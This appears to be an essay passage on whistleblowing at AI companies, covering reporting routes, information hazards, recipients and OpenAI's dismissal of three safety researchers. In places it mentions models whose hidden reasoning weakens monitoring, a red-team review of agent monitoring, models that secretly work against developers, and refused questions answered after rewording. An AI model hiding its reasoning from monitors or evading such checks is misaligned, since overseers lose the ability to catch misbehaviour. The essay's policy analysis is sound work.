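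Staff in the EU have firmer protection. A company must keep a reporter's identity from unauthorized staff, and a person who reports anonymously remains protected if her employer later identifies and punishes her. In the European appendix to its policy, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity, or details that could identify her, without her explicit consent unless the law requires it. AIWI points out that this promise appears nowhere else in the policy. In the rest of the policy, OpenAI promises to share the information only with people who need to know it, and the company decides who they are.

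External reports can expose people too. If an authority asks for the evaluation logs, the company learns where the complaint came from and may suspect the same seven people. But if the engineer reports internally first, the company can start looking for her, and even dismiss her, before any authority has heard from her. If her concern was a securities violation, the Dodd-Frank Act would then not protect her, just as it did not protect Somers. If she writes to an authority first, it has a dated record of her concern, which could help her show that a later dismissal was retaliation.

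#### Does retaliation depend on the route?

An internal-first rule might protect staff from their own mistakes if reporting internally were much safer for them than going outside. The available evidence can't establish whether it is.

In the meta-analysis *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in total. They examined how the person, the circumstances and the type of wrongdoing related to whistleblowing and retaliation, and concluded that the circumstances might be the best predictor of retaliation. This suggests that the same written policy could be safe to use at one company and dangerous at another.

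Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found that these factors were more closely related to people's intention to report than to whether they actually reported. An AI company that asks its staff whether they would use its hotline may therefore learn less than it hopes about what they would do with a real concern.

Studies that directly compare the two routes are small. Among 33 people whose employers had wrongfully fired them for reporting wrongdoing, those who had gone outside suffered more extensive retaliation than those who had reported internally. But even before reporting, those who went outside had stronger evidence and had worked at their organisation for less time. They also tended to be more effective in changing its practices.

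Any of these differences might explain the harsher treatment. An employer has more to fear from someone with good evidence, and it may find a newcomer easier to attack than an employee of 20 years. Some external reporters first report internally and go outside when nobody listens, so part of the hostility may date from the internal report. Employers had fired all 33, so the comparison can't show which route makes dismissal more likely.

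AIWI, however, warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure is a share of cases, so it doesn't show how risky internal or external reporting is.

In the British advice line records, 91% of first reports were internal. If 1,000 people reported in those proportions, 910 internally and 90 externally, and one in ten suffered retaliation on either route, there would be 91 internal cases and 9 external ones. Internal reporters would account for 91% of the retaliation even though both routes were equally dangerous.

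A fair comparison of internal and external reporting would have to count everyone who used each route, including those who suffered no retaliation, and match them by the seriousness of the concern, the strength of the evidence and their seniority. Without that comparison, a company has little basis for telling staff that the internal route is safer. If the risk depends mostly on the circumstances, the employee can probably judge it better than the person who wrote the policy, because she knows her manager and how the last person who complained was treated.

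### How long is it worth waiting?

A simple model can show when the benefit of hearing from the company first outweighs the delay. The model and its numbers are invented for the engineer's case and don't come from any published study.

She can either report inside, wait *w* days and go to an authority only if the company hasn't fixed the fault, or report to the company and the authority on the same day. Let *q* be the chance that the company fixes the fault after an internal report, *H* the harm the fault does per day, and *C* the burden of an outside report, including officials' time, the company's legal bills and the risk of a leak. Assume that any fix by the company would come no later than the authority's.

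If the company fixes the fault, waiting does no extra harm and avoids an unnecessary outside report. The expected saving is *qC*. If the company doesn't fix it, she makes the outside report anyway, *w* days later than she could have. The expected loss is (1 − *q*)*Hw*. Waiting is the cheaper plan when

*qC* > (1 − *q*)*Hw*

Suppose *q*, the chance that the company will fix the fault, is 0.8. Let *C* be 10 and *H* be 1, which makes an outside report as bad as ten days of harm. The expected saving from waiting is then 8. The expected loss is 6 for a 30-day wait, which is worthwhile, and 18 for a 90-day wait, which is not. The saving and the loss are equal at 40 days.

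The result depends heavily on *q*. The longest worthwhile wait rises to 90 days if the company is 90% likely to fix the fault, and falls to 10 days if the chance is 50%. So it may be right to wait a long time if somebody forgot the test, but only very briefly if a senior manager chose to skip it, and the engineer doesn't know which happened. At the 4% success rate from the British advice line, even half a day would be too long, though that rate probably understates how often managers fix problems.

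#### With ten days until release

The fault harms nobody before the release. If an authority could act as soon as it received the report, a 30-day wait would add only the 20 days of harm after the release, and the expected loss would fall from 6 to 4. If the authority needed ten days or more to act, all 30 days of waiting would add harm, because the model would already be in use, and the expected loss would stay at 6. Either way the loss is less than 8, so waiting still looks better.

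This assumes the harm stops when somebody fixes the fault, which is not true of every release. A person could use the model to plan an attack in the first week, and withdrawing the model later would not undo that. Suppose the release alone does irreversible harm of 100, and an authority told today would have a one in four chance of preventing it. By waiting 30 days, the engineer gives up that chance in the 20% of cases where the company does nothing, which adds 0.2 × 0.25 × 100 = 5 to the expected loss. The total is now between 9 and 11, and waiting is the worse plan. A two-day wait would add far less to the expected loss and leave the authority eight days to act.

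#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the company is equally likely to act, and acts equally fast, whether or not an authority is watching. Outside scrutiny could raise *q* by persuading managers who would otherwise have ignored the report, and it could make the company act faster. Suppose that the AI model is already in use, and that the company would take 20 days to run the missing test if left alone but 5 days once an authority had written to it. The early outside report would save 15 days of harm in the 80% of cases where the company acts, an average of 12 days, which is more than the whole saving from waiting. Scrutiny might also have the opposite effect, if managers who felt accused handed everything to their lawyers and stopped talking to the engineer.

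The company bears much of *C*, while the public may bear most of *H*, so a company that sets the waiting period for its own convenience will tend to make it too long. The formula also omits retaliation against the engineer and evidence that disappears while she waits.

The model also has her decide on the first day how long to wait, although she will learn more later. Suppose the head of testing tells her on day 2 that everyone knows about the missing test and the release will go ahead. She might then put the chance of a fix at 10%, which would make it a mistake to wait more than about another day. Under parallel reporting, she could write to the authority that afternoon. Under a 30-day rule, she would have to wait another 28 days, and the AI model would be in use for the last 20 of them.

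## Does reporting outside leak secrets or dangerous information?

Every outside report carries some risk that the information will reach a person who misuses it. AI companies have more reason than most employers to worry about this, because the evidence for a safety concern can itself be dangerous. The logs that the engineer was reading could contain four kinds of sensitive material:

- **Trade secrets**, such as the model's design or training methods. A leak would mainly hurt the company, by helping its competitors.
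- **Security details**, such as where the company stores the model and who can copy it. A thief could use them to steal it.
- **Biological or cyber detail**, such as the model's answers to test questions about pathogens or about breaking into computer systems. An attacker could use them against people who have nothing to do with the company.
- **Personal data**, such as users' conversations or the names of colleagues.

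The four kinds of information differ in how much of the damage from a leak can be repaired, though a confidentiality agreement can treat them all alike. If security details leak and nobody has used them yet, the company can change its passwords and move its files. It can sue a competitor over a trade secret and perhaps recover some of the money, but nobody can take back a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous.

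### Information hazards

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The risk can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen (a data hazard), or from a general idea alone, if a capable person could work out the details (an idea hazard).

Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to search through, and publicity can help them find the ones worth trying. A news story about a model that is unusually good at helping with one type of attack could therefore do some harm even if it included none of the model's answers.

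The harm from a leak is hard to reverse because people can copy and remember the information. The biologist Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, warns that a single well-meaning scientist could "irretrievably release" dangerous information.

The danger also depends on who receives the information. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that people differ in the money, equipment and practical skill they have to turn information into a weapon. The paper recommends disclosing hazardous information in the way that gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. On that view, a confidential letter to an official carries very different risks from a social media post with the same wording.

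Too much secrecy can also do harm. In 2013, researchers described what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. Lewis and colleagues note that this also severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. An AI company that lets no outsider see its capability tests could leave a similar mistake uncorrected.

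Bostrom adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests. AI companies decide what to mark as confidential, and that can include embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI kept its exit agreements secret, for example, but publishing them didn't help anyone build a weapon or steal a model.

### What a report needs to contain

The engineer can report the skipped test without revealing anything about the test's content. She could write something like this:

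> The company plans to release its next model on 14 March. Its published safety framework requires a particular test for dangerous capabilities before every major release. As of 4 March, the model's evaluation log has no record of this test. I do not know whether another team ran a substitute or a manager approved an exception, but the evaluation log and any record of approved exceptions should show whether either happened.

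The engineer's report includes no test question, model answer, score or storage location. It identifies the promise and the records that would show whether the company kept it, which gives an authority something to check. An authority with the power to demand documents can then get the logs from the company and decide how to store them, so the logs never have to pass through the engineer's personal email.

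If the company sees the report, though, the mention of the evaluation log could help identify her. Writing "the company's testing records" instead would protect her better but give officials more to search through.

She may also worry that someone will alter the log before an authority asks for it. To help officials detect any changes, she could include the log's cryptographic hash in her report. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. Officials could calculate the hash of the file the company gave them and compare it with hers. Nobody could realistically reconstruct a long log from its hash. The method works only for a fixed copy, such as a dated archive, because new entries would also change the hash.

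Leaving out the details is harder if the company ran the test but the engineer thinks it was too easy. Suppose she finds that the model refuses the test's questions but answers them when she rewords them slightly. Her reworded questions would be the best evidence, but an attacker could use them too. She can still tell an authority that simple rewording gets the model to answer questions it refused in the test, that she has left out the examples because they are dangerous, and that an expert should examine them somewhere secure. But the official would have to find an expert before knowing whether she was right.

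### Giving trade secrets to the government

American law protects some employees who do need to disclose a trade secret. Section 1833(b), in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions, gives a person immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law if the disclosure meets these conditions:

1. The person makes it in confidence.
2. It goes to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
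3. Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers documents that a person files under seal in a lawsuit, and it applies to contractors and consultants as well as employees. Staff do not have to tell their employer first. Confidentiality agreements must mention the immunity or refer to a company policy on reporting suspected violations. If an employee's agreement does neither, the employer can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees if it sues that employee over a trade secret.

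If the skipped test was part of the framework that California's SB 53 requires, the engineer could suspect a violation of the law and send even the secret parts of the log to the state's Attorney General. If she thought the test was too easy but couldn't connect that to any law, she would not meet the third condition.

The immunity also applies only to trade-secret law, so a company might still claim that she broke her confidentiality agreement, although SB 53 and the other whistleblower laws restrict such claims for many reports. The immunity does not excuse unlawful access, such as using a colleague's password to open the log, and it doesn't mention journalists, private evaluators or foreign authorities.

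The last omission matters for anyone in the United States who wants to report to authorities in London or Brussels. Under the same provisions, a person who passes on a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, can go to prison for up to 15 years. A safety report is very different from ordinary espionage, but the immunity would not protect the person who sent it if a prosecutor disagreed. The US government also treats access to the most capable models as a security matter. In June 2026 it barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, according to The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*. A report like the one above, without technical detail, would carry much less risk.

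The immunity covers disclosures to lawyers, so the engineer can show a lawyer the full evidence before deciding what to send. The lawyer can tell her which details to remove and can pass on the report without naming her.

### Which recipients can protect a report and act on it?

#### The California Attorney General

SB 53, which lets covered employees report to the Attorney General, exempts their reports from the state's public records law. The Attorney General may share these reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The exemption applies only to reports from covered employees, so an employee outside a safety role can't rely on it.

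The office's lawyers can compare a published promise with a log, but they would probably need outside help to judge whether a test was hard enough. They can go to court, as they did against OpenAI in November 2026.

#### The European AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened a reporting tool for AI staff in November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the world's first specialised AI whistleblowing channel. Anyone with a professional connection to a company the office supervises can use it. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) says this includes contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The office also welcomes reports about activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, so the concern need not be a clear breach of the AI Act.

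The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* was designed to guard against leaks. Three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, and they need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The tool's page describes a secure inbox through which people can attach documents and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. The engineer could therefore send a report with minimal detail and hold back everything sensitive until an official asks for it. She would need to use this form rather than the Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires people to give their identity and contact details.

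AIWI expects the office's staff to understand technical reports better than most authorities. But AIWI advised on the channel's policies. It also acknowledges that it can't verify the protections in practice and that the office has yet to prove it can enforce the law. The office may also be too slow for the engineer, because it promises to say within 14 working days whether it can handle a case, and her company plans to release the model in ten days.

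Staff outside the EU can use the tool too. They get the same confidentiality but no EU protection against retaliation. Americans who include trade secrets would not have the immunity.

#### The New York Attorney General

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct through her office's confidential portal (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Maimin and McGee (2019), in *New York Attorney General’s Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*, describe the portal, which predates her appeal, as the first in the country to take fully electronic, confidential complaints. At its launch, people who wanted to stay anonymous had to use Tor, a browser that hides a user's location on the internet, according to Cadwalader's *NY AG Launches Online Whistleblower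 Portal*.

A less secure government form can expose what people write. Straight Arrow's *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs* quotes submissions to another form run by the New York attorney general's office, about the conduct of immigration officers. The outlet obtained them under the state's freedom of information law and published one sender's name. Nothing suggests that the office would release whistleblower complaints in the same way, but this is a good reason to check which form one is using.

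In November 2026, New York Attorney General James set up a unit to enforce AI laws and give technical help to investigators across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit may not be ready to handle a difficult technical report, because the office was still looking for attorneys to staff it, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

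The office can already act under data security and computer fraud laws. From January 2027, it can also enforce the RAISE Act. That law requires developers to disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. New York was reportedly among the states that subpoenaed internal documents from OpenAI in June 2026, so the office may not need an employee to supply sensitive files.

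Someone who accepts the Attorney General's invitation without first trying to notify her employer could still lose the protection of New York's whistleblower law, unless one of its exceptions applies.

#### Safety institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models, so their staff already work with the kind of evidence that would puzzle an attorney general's office. Neither exists mainly to receive employee complaints. Before sending anything sensitive, the engineer would need to ask what channel they could offer, because ordinary email would be a poor choice.

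Neither institute can order a company to run a test or delay a release. But an institute already testing the model could make a routine request for all the results the company's framework requires. The company would then have to explain the missing results without necessarily learning that an employee had pointed them out. This depends on the company's cooperation, which the company can withdraw. CAISI is part of the federal government, so the trade-secret immunity should cover a confidential report to its officials about a suspected violation of law. It would not cover a report to the UK institute.

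#### Legislators

Members of Congress and their staff take information from whistleblowers. Committees can demand documents and question executives in public, but they cannot halt a release themselves. Few legislative offices have anyone who could assess a capability test.

Government offices differ widely in how well they protect a report. The US Constitution shields members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a member who thought the public should know could read a confidential report aloud. A report to a legislator should therefore contain only what the writer could accept being made public.

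#### Outside evaluators

An evaluator such as METR may understand a disputed test better than any authority. It may also already hold similar material under its agreement with the company, in which case an additional leak does less harm. But that agreement may restrict what the evaluator can do with a tip, and the engineer probably won't know its terms. The evaluator also has no legal power over the company. It can ask questions, publish its doubts where the agreement allows, or stop working with the company.

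#### The press

Many news organisations accept encrypted tips, and reporters commonly promise to protect their sources. But reporters normally ask the company for comment before publishing, which alerts it to the leak. A reporter who can't assess technical evidence may also show it to several experts, any of whom could pass it on.

Publicity can still work quickly, as it did with OpenAI's exit terms. That story required company documents but no hazardous detail. In a story about dangerous capabilities, the reporter must decide what to leave out, and can't take back a hazardous detail published by mistake.

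#### Choosing between them

| Recipient | Can it judge a disputed test? | Can it make the company act? | Most likely way for content to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | With outside help | Yes, through the courts | Sharing with other agencies |
| European AI Office | Probably | Yes, but unproven | Unclear; few people see reports |
| New York Attorney General | Perhaps, once its new unit has staff | Yes, through the courts | Use of the wrong form |
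| UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | Yes | No | Ordinary email |
| Legislators | Rarely | Indirectly, through hearings | A member decides to make it public |
| Outside evaluator | Yes | No | Unclear; depends on its agreement with the company |
| Press | With experts' help | Indirectly, through publicity | Publication |

The bodies best able to understand a dangerous detail generally can't compel the company to act, and those with legal power often need help with the science. An attorney general's office is enough for a report about the skipped test. If the concern is that a test may be too easy, the engineer could send a short report to an authority and suggest that it consult a safety institute about the details.

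### Does the danger justify a rule about order?

Information hazards are a good reason to limit what a report contains and who receives it, but a much weaker reason to make staff report internally first. A 30-day wait prevents a leak only if the company resolves the concern in that time, making an outside report unnecessary. Otherwise, the outside report can contain the same dangerous details as one sent on the first day.

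Internal reports can spread dangerous details too. Staff at an outside company that runs the hotline, the compliance team and the experts it consults may all see them. So the engineer should leave her reworded questions out of the first internal report, just as she leaves them out of a letter to an official.

#### When one person can decide for everyone

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom and colleagues give a better argument for consulting someone first. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but the most optimistic member disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The details soon become widely known, so one scientist has in effect decided for the whole group.

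This risk grows quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose seven people know a detail that should not be published, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Now suppose each must first get the agreement of one other person, outside the seven, who also has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Each person's chance of publishing falls to 0.25%, and the chance that the detail gets out falls to under 2%.

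There is a strong case for getting a second opinion before public disclosure, but it need not come from someone at the company. A lawyer or an official could give one, and might judge more independently than a manager with a stake in the release. The case is much weaker for a confidential report to an authority, because the official can still keep the details private.

Requiring staff to exhaust internal channels before going outside creates the opposite danger. One manager who wrongly believes that a model is safe can hold up a warning, even if the other six people with access to the logs disagree.

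#### Unfixed flaws

The order of reporting matters more when the report describes a weakness that someone could exploit today. Suppose the engineer discovers that an outsider could copy the model from the company's servers. The company can fix this, but until it does, each additional person who knows how to do it adds to the risk. Similarly, security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish the details only after the maker has had time to fix it.

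A company could reasonably require staff to tell its security team about such a flaw before sharing the technical details with anyone else. But that does not justify keeping the flaw's existence from an authority. The same morning, the engineer could tell an official that the model is at risk of theft, that she has informed the security team, and that she will supply details through a safe route if the company fails to act.

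#### Concerns that can't be stated safely

Sometimes even a general description would reveal dangerous information. Suppose the engineer notices that two of the model's apparently harmless abilities would together help someone make a weapon. If she names both abilities, she creates an idea hazard, because she reveals the idea even if she leaves out every technical detail.

She can still write to an authority on the first day to say that she has a serious concern she should not put in writing, and ask for a secure meeting. That message reveals almost nothing. But the authority may have no expert to send or no safe place to keep the details. In that case, the company's security team might be the only suitable recipient, at least for a few days, and it would make sense to require her to report the details there first.

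Such a rule would need to define dangerous details narrowly, as things like weapon-making instructions and unfixed, exploitable flaws. If managers could apply it to anything they considered sensitive, they could apply it to the fact that nobody ran the test. The company could avoid most of the problem by setting up, in advance, a secure way for employees to send dangerous details to a safety institute without a manager's help.

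## What do OpenAI's dismissals of three safety researchers show?

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after investigating a leak. The case exposes a gap in OpenAI's published policy, which explains how staff can report to a public authority but not how they should deal with an outside evaluator. Neither side has published the evidence, so the case can't establish whether OpenAI punished the three for raising concerns. The case also doesn't test OpenAI's promise to protect people who report to authorities, since there is no public sign that any of the three had done so.

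### The leak investigation

All three had worked on monitorability, which is people's ability to follow a model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check it for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve monitorability. By the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning.

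The fullest public account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal investigation, available in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

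OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak says he was the company's main technical contact for that work. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to delete messages automatically. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week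 later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at 2 pm.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

### What each side says

OpenAI's research leaders said on 9 October that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Their statement, reprinted in The Indian Express, doesn't specify the information or what each person did with it. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details.

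The researchers say they never received a written explanation. By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, as the researcher tells it | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with an outside party, METR, through channels OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
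| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself. That makes it hard to tell what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

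Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that often covers AI safety, thinks the stated reasons were weak and probably pretexts, partly because they differed even though the meetings were simultaneous. That combination is weak evidence of a pretext, because one investigation can uncover different misconduct by three people, and an employer may hold the meetings at the same time so that nobody can warn the others. OpenAI's silence about the details isn't strong evidence either, since companies often keep personnel matters private.

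The disappearing messages don't establish whether the researchers leaked anything. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping records of what its staff tell an outside organisation, especially when it suspects a leak. But people also delete messages to protect sensitive material in case someone steals their phone. The setting that made OpenAI suspicious may also have deleted evidence that would have cleared the researchers.

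#### The researchers' letter

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they addressed it to board members, the Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory groups. They denied being the source for The Information's article and wrote that they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had acted "within the working norms of the time". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni's work included removing sensitive details from material before he shared it.

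Both sides could be partly right about the rules. OpenAI may have had a clear written policy that staff who worked closely with outside researchers did not follow strictly, perhaps with their managers' knowledge. If so, the dismissed researchers could have broken the policy while doing what they understood to be normal.

The letter asked OpenAI to go ahead with its plans for outside auditors, keep its models monitorable and maintain an open dialogue between its staff and other safety researchers. OpenAI replied that it agreed on monitorability and was already finalising contracts with outside assessors.

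The researchers' main worry was the effect on their former colleagues. Korbak told the Journal that people still at OpenAI were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, which says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Still, employees who want to avoid being dismissed can't tell from OpenAI's public explanation whether they should stop using Signal, talking to Greenblatt or talking to METR. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the rule it believes the three broke, without publishing the evidence against them.

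### Concerns they had already raised inside

A rule requiring staff to report internally first would probably have changed little about how the three raised their safety concerns. They say they had warned colleagues about designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Balesni says he took the matter as far as a board member. Korbak says he also objected internally that METR would not get enough access for its investigation. OpenAI told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups could not view the company's intellectual property.

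Their internal warnings could matter in court, because SB 53 also protects safety staff who warn a manager about a catastrophic danger. The researchers would need to show that they had reasonable cause to believe that models that are harder to monitor posed such a danger, and that their warnings contributed to their dismissals. There is no public sign that any of them has sued. A lawsuit might be the best chance for an independent body to examine the evidence.

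The search for the leak also shows how a company could discover a lawful report by accident. Suppose an employee had drafted a letter to the Attorney General on her personal phone, and security officers asked her to unlock the phone while investigating an unrelated leak. She would have to refuse, which might look suspicious, or risk revealing the letter. A policy that allows confidential external reports therefore also needs rules for leak investigations, such as limiting searches to messages with the suspected recipient.

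### Evaluation, advice or a report?

METR is a private nonprofit, so OpenAI's rule about reporting freely to public authorities doesn't cover it. What Korbak could tell METR depended on OpenAI's instructions for the investigation. The company has not published them, so outsiders can't judge whether he exceeded his permission.

Greenblatt's changing roles made the boundaries harder to see. He was an outside expert when he wrote his proposal, became part of an official investigation when METR hired him as a contractor, and has since joined METR's staff.

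Suppose a researcher in Korbak's position had told Greenblatt in August that OpenAI's monitoring might soon miss more of its agents' reasoning. Greenblatt might have needed this to interpret the logs, which would make the message part of the evaluation. The researcher might also have wanted his advice as an expert on monitorability. If managers were ignoring the problem, the message would also be a warning to someone outside the company. Under OpenAI's policy, the message's purpose would matter less than whether it contained confidential information and whether the researcher had permission to send it.

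The three activities differ mainly in who decides what to share. In an evaluation, the company agrees to answer certain questions. Someone who asks an outside expert for advice can usually describe the problem without confidential details. Someone who reports a concern may need to pass on exactly what the company would prefer to keep back. To separate them, a policy would have to cover at least these points:

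- which people at the evaluator staff may talk to, including contractors, and when that permission begins and ends
- which subjects are off limits, with examples close to the boundary
- which messaging apps staff may use and how long they must keep the messages
- who can authorise an exception, and where they record it
- whether staff may volunteer a concern that the evaluator has not asked about
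- whether managers may find out who raised it

Even a good list would leave difficult cases. Anyone who proposes avoiding designs that hide a model's reasoning has to describe those designs, at least in general terms. If one company has found that such a design works well, even a general description may encourage competitors to try it. OpenAI had some reason to worry about this, and Pachocki warned of an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. The researchers wanted to prevent this race too, but companies will find it hard to negotiate an agreement if nobody is allowed to say what it would prohibit.

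### What Anthropic and OpenAI let METR see

Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic announced that it would give METR much broader access than OpenAI had allowed in a pilot that summer. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It would let evaluators examine the material and publish their conclusions.

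OpenAI's pilot was separate from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In the pilot, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitored its own agents (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The terms in the table also come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

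| Term | METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Two |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Internal code, documents and details of the monitoring system; escorted on site |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | A broad public summary of a 61-page internal report |
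| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrowly defined ones, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI could require them, and the evaluators could not independently disclose them |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers |

An evaluator's right to question redactions in public is important because it lets readers know that something is missing and whether the evaluator thinks it matters. METR has said OpenAI redacted some findings from the pilot. METR and Redwood Research expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

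Anthropic's terms are the more generous of the two arrangements, but they exclude customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, which is the internal design of a model. Architecture was at the centre of the OpenAI dispute, and Anthropic says details of its own architectures have a high risk of leaking. An Anthropic employee with the same worry as Balesni and Korbak could presumably tell METR that monitoring was getting harder, but perhaps not describe the design that was causing it.

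Redactions can also remove a lot of evidence. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from a little-known news site, reports that METR interviewed about 15 staff. It also reports that METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR was at least able to tell readers about the redactions.

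### Can staff speak to evaluators in confidence?

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That should make it much easier for an employee to answer METR's questions without fearing an accusation of leaking. But conversations with colleagues aren't necessarily confidential, so permission to talk to METR doesn't guarantee that managers won't learn who said what.

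On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff. NDTV reports the proposal but doesn't say whether Anthropic accepted it. In OpenAI's summer pilot, the evaluators had escorts on site and used company devices that never left the building. The escorts may not have attended the interviews, but an employee with a complaint about her manager could reasonably have wondered who would hear about it.

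On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

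Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has published a term that affects staff. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

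Suppose the engineer tells Apollo that nobody ran the required test. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, but the question might reveal that somebody had talked, and only about seven people can read the logs. Apollo would protect her better by asking for all the test records and finding the gap itself, but it could do this only if its agreement covered those records. The restriction has a reasonable purpose, since an employee can be mistaken and OpenAI would have to answer for a false claim in a public report. But it means she can't count on an evaluator to publish her concern.

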